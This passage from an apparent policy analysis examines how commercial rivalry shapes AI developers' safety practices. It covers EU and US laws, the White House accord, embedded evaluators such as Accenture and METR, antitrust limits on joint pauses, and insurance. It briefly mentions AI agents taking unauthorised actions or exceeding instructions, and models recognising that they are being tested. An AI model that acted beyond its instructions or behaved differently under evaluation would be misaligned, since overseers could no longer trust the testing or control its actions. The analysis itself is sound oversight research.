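Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Wan and colleagues also divided the companies by region, openness and other traits, and trying several divisions makes a striking result more likely. The bigger problem is that the three leaders differ from OpenAI and Google in other ways. They aren't competing to train the most capable model, so they may lose less by revealing how they work. They also prepared their own reports for the index, and companies that did so scored considerably higher.

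In the AI Safety Index, developers that depend more on enterprise customers seem to rank higher. Anthropic, which depends on them most, ranks above OpenAI, and both rank above Google and Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising. But safety might have come first, with a reputation for caution attracting business customers. SaferAI's scores don't fit the pattern. Meta scored higher than Amazon and Microsoft, which sell heavily to businesses and both received 18%, and higher than Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses and came last.

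Because there are so few companies, one founder's beliefs or one country's laws can create differences between them that look like the effect of their customers. Following the same company over time is more informative. Anthropic had about twelve times as many large customers in September 2026 as a year earlier, but its AI Safety Index score did not improve, going from 2.67 in December to 2.66 in July.

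This is only weak evidence against the idea that customers encourage caution. The index weights catastrophic risks and public disclosure heavily, so Anthropic could have made its agents much safer for a factory without improving its grade. A better test would compare reliability and controls before and after a developer won large industrial customers, but nobody has published such a comparison.

### What nobody has compared

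No comparison covers the safety terms in industrial contracts. The Transparency Index comes closest. Its questions cover developers' five largest enterprise users and their safeguards for enterprises, but not who can shut an agent down, how soon the developer must report an accident, or whether the customer can keep a version it has already tested. Two developers with the same grade in every index could therefore offer a refinery very different protection.

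No one publishes incident rates per deployment. Suppose one developer reports ten unauthorised actions in a million agent runs, and another reports five in 100,000. The second has half as many incidents but five times the rate. Developers don't disclose comparable run counts, so we can't calculate these rates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers would also need to agree on what counts as an incident and monitor their agents equally closely, or the one with the best monitoring would appear the most dangerous.

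The third gap, the time spent on testing, matters most for judging the effect of rivalry. The AI Safety Index covers whether outside experts had meaningful access before release, and the Transparency Index covers who they were, but neither ranks developers by how long the testing lasted. The Financial Times' report of shorter tests covered only OpenAI. To compare developers, we would need to know when each finished training the version it sold, when testers received that version and when customers did. Those three dates, collected for every major model, would show whether developers test for less time after a close rival releases a better model.

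## Could common rules remove the penalty for caution?

Common rules could remove most of the penalty for caution, because a developer is unlikely to lose a contract by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. Laws in the EU and several US states require developers to assess or disclose risks, but those described below set no minimum testing period or single safety standard for all models. They apply to frontier developers regardless of their customers, so this is evidence about competition in general.

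### Why a shared delay is cheaper

In the earlier example, a developer that could lose the contract to a faster rival would accept 20 times as much added risk as one whose fees would only be delayed. A rule that makes both companies test for three more months removes that extra incentive to take risks, because the contract is still available when they finish. Similarly, in the race model, a minimum safety level that slows every team equally doesn't change which team is ahead.

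To remove the penalty for caution, a common rule has to bind every rival that could take the contract. Siemens already works with Alibaba Cloud, so a rule for American developers alone might send some manufacturers elsewhere. Somebody also has to check that developers comply, and a developer has to lose more from a breach than it gains from the head start. Even a good rule has a drawback, since a factory would wait three months longer for a better model whichever developer it chose.

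### What the laws require

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirements | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |
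| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar large developers | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
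| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the board committee | No legal penalty |

The EU's rules come closest to a common standard. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* says they raise the minimum level of safety practice in a coordinated way. But each developer still writes its own framework and proposes how much risk is acceptable. One developer could test a model for a month and another for four, and the Commission might accept both.

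The cap on EU fines is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic earned $4.59 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 couldn't exceed about $138 million. That is a quarter of the $550 million that a 30-day delay might cost under the 10% assumption used earlier. In 2027 the cap will rise to about $1.5 billion if Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue in 2026 merely matches its third. Even then, Anthropic could expect to save money by breaking a rule to avoid the delay if it put its chance of the maximum fine below about 37%. An order to withdraw the model could cost much more, so it is probably the stronger deterrent.

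State fines are tiny by comparison. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. SB 53 matters more because it makes a developer's published framework legally binding. But this also lets a developer reduce its legal risk by promising less, which may partly be why Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of catastrophic risk, injury and death, so a break-in like the one at the Australian health portal might not qualify, even though customers would want to know about it.

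### What the White House accord adds

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to make sure the models don't hack into systems unintentionally. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, checks that these controls work. Both report to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure any problems are fixed.

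All six companies made the same promises, which should reduce the disadvantage of hiring auditors. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common auditor or require a single testing method. A developer that hires a strict auditor could still lose time compared with one that hires a lenient auditor. The four layers of control also don't require a company to delay a model unless fixing a problem requires it.

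The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, so the accord could become more demanding. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step". Basu (2026) was less impressed in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

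### What has changed in Congress and the states

One state's law can work like a national rule, since no frontier developer is likely to give up its customers in California to avoid publishing a safety framework. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the technology industry wants Congress to replace such laws with a single standard.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The original version would have barred states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would let states keep laws that protect people better than the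 federal one. Trahan hasn't released the full text, and it isn't clear who would decide which law is more protective.

A federal maximum or a federal minimum would bind every developer that sells across the United States, so either could reduce the penalty for caution. After an accident, a state could immediately require more of every developer under a federal minimum, but would have to wait for Congress under a maximum. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a similar objection to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, telling a panel on 1 December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

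On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for smaller businesses. That is a good argument against some AI laws, but it is weaker against rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, because companies that spend that much on computing can also afford lawyers in each state.

The Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has that authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President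 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure has worked faster than lawsuits. Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

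Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a law on frontier developers would need Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster, and Democrats will now hold 30 governorships.

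### Asking rivals to slow down together

Developers could also try to agree on a slower pace themselves. In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that all frontier developers first admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate their pace, and that governments finally cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

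Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to give outside evaluators similar access. Giving access is much less of a sacrifice than slowing down, because a developer can keep training at full speed with evaluators on site. Anthropic, too, said it would continue to train and release frontier models while working with evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

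Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, took a similar view. If a company isn't confident that a product is safe, he said, "then don't release it" (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). The advice is sensible, and OpenAI followed it when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But it doesn't address cases where the threat of losing customers to a rival makes a company confident too easily. Nvidia also sells chips to most of the developers that would slow down.

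Trump objected to the idea itself, saying three days before he signed the accord that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration has repeatedly presented AI as a contest for American leadership. If American companies slowed down but Chinese developers kept going, the penalty for caution would remain between countries. This is a real difficulty, which Amodei's third step is meant to address. The objection is weaker against a short delay while the American companies are well ahead, because they could wait and still keep some of their lead.

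### How competition law limits a joint pause

An agreement among developers to slow down might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm against its benefits, but they automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release any new model before March. A court could see that as two companies limiting output, and a manufacturer that paid more as a result could sue for three times its loss. If they agreed instead to test each other's models, as they did in 2025, they would still be competing for customers.

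*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by Nicholas Felstead, lists several forms of cooperation, including joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared computing for safety work, common standards, and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. A pause agreement would do the most to remove the penalty for caution, but it also looks the most like a limit on output. Sharing information can be risky too if the companies exchange commercially sensitive details, such as launch dates or prices.

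Developers already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Few details of how the sharing works are public. Felstead worries that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could stop rivals from doing more. The guidelines on cooperation between competitors that US antitrust agencies published in 2000 were some help, but the agencies withdrew them in 2024. That year Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law permits.

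Felstead recommends new guidance, or a law modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Under the US law on joint research, courts must weigh a project's benefits, and companies that notify the government in advance face ordinary rather than triple damages. That law fits joint testing well but doesn't obviously cover an agreement on release dates, so a pause would probably need its own exemption.

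A good reason to keep any exemption narrow is that the leading developers could use a "safety" pause to hold back a cheaper challenger or keep prices high, and a utility buying an agent would have no way to tell whether the pause was really for safety. The danger would be smaller if the companies published the threshold for a pause in advance, an outsider judged whether a model had crossed it, and the pause ended on a fixed date.

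Governments can also impose the delay themselves, without the companies having to agree. The US government intervened quickly at Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but it singled out particular companies, so its interventions didn't work as a common rule.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Developers can easily cheat on a common rule if no outsider can check what they do internally. Evaluators embedded in the companies could do this. They could also make Anthropic's own policy stricter in practice, because its duty to delay can depend on strong evidence that its rivals have contained the risk, and evaluators inside those rivals could supply that evidence.

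Anthropic announced on 18 September that the consultancy Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, led by its AI business, Faculty. They will try to make models misbehave, assess whether the models act as their developers intend, and test the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment "in AI safety", so the sum isn't simply a fee for evaluating Claude.

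Accenture also makes money when companies adopt Claude. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its models. Both are also investing in a centre inside Accenture that designs new products using Claude. Accenture's sales page promises clients "faster deployment with less risk" and advertises a security platform it launched with Anthropic. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude agents often exceeded their instructions, their colleagues would find it harder to sell those agents to a factory.

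Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. One is that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier developers (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture fails that condition. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but the companies haven't announced any such arrangement.

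Financial auditing offers a precedent. Arthur Andersen collected both auditing and consulting fees from the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. US law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

Accenture could still be honest. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would provide only about 0.3% of the company's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture also has a similar sales partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), which makes it less dependent on Claude. And Anthropic's services firm competes with large consultancies, as Fortune (2026) points out, so Accenture has some reason not to flatter it. But these opposing interests don't make Accenture independent, and its ties to both developers could even make it reluctant to criticise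 frontier models in general.

The main safeguard is that Accenture won't be the only evaluator. The agreement isn't exclusive, and Anthropic says funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out the tension between that view and the decision to pay Accenture. The joint press release doesn't mention any barrier between Accenture's evaluators and the consultants who sell Claude. Obvious first steps would be such a barrier and a right to publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

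### What METR can see and publish

In October Anthropic gave stronger rights to METR, the non-profit that had earlier reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights for now. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

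METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. Both developers choose their own evaluators, so they might not invite a demanding one back.

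Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while Anthropic can release a model even if METR publishes a warning about it.

METR also can't see customers' data. That protects a refinery's secrets, but it also prevents METR from checking how Claude behaves in the refinery. Unless the customer reported it, METR could miss a fault that appears only when an agent works with a particular plant's records.

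### When insurance makes a developer more careful

Insurers could also check on developers, with their own money at stake. They can charge a careless company more, inspect it, or refuse to cover it. But insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the first effect outweighs the second. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but it didn't fund the research. A developer may take too little care partly because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $500 billion of damage, the developer could pay only $100 billion, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would cut the annual chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%.

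| Arrangement | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Is it worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million (0.05% of $100 billion) | No |
| Full insurance, with a price that follows the risk | $250 million (0.05% of $500 billion) | Yes |
| Full insurance at a fixed price | Nothing | No |

Insurance helps in the middle row because the developer now pays for the whole risk through its premium. In the bottom row it makes things worse, because the developer gains nothing from the safeguard. The result depends on whether the insurer can tell that the safeguard works, which is hard when models may recognise that they are being tested. It also depends on the size of the policy. If the insurer covered only $1 billion of the damage, the safeguard would still save the developer only about $50 million.

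Sceptics have found cases in which insurers did little to prevent harm. Some underpriced their policies to win customers, and others encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. Competition between insurers can therefore weaken safety much as competition between developers can, because a strict insurer may lose business to a lenient one.

Trout expects insurance to add least where customers already punish carelessness, as they would if a maintenance agent damaged a client's pumps, and most for catastrophes that harm people outside the contract. He therefore proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover all of these developers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

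Under such a mandate, every developer would have to pay for its risks, and a careful one would have an advantage because it would pay less than its rivals. Developers that owned the insurer together would also share the cost of one another's accidents, so each would have reason to demand better safeguards from the others. But the insurer would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, and it would be owned by the companies it was supposed to discipline. Trout doesn't expect this kind of insurance to appear without government intervention.
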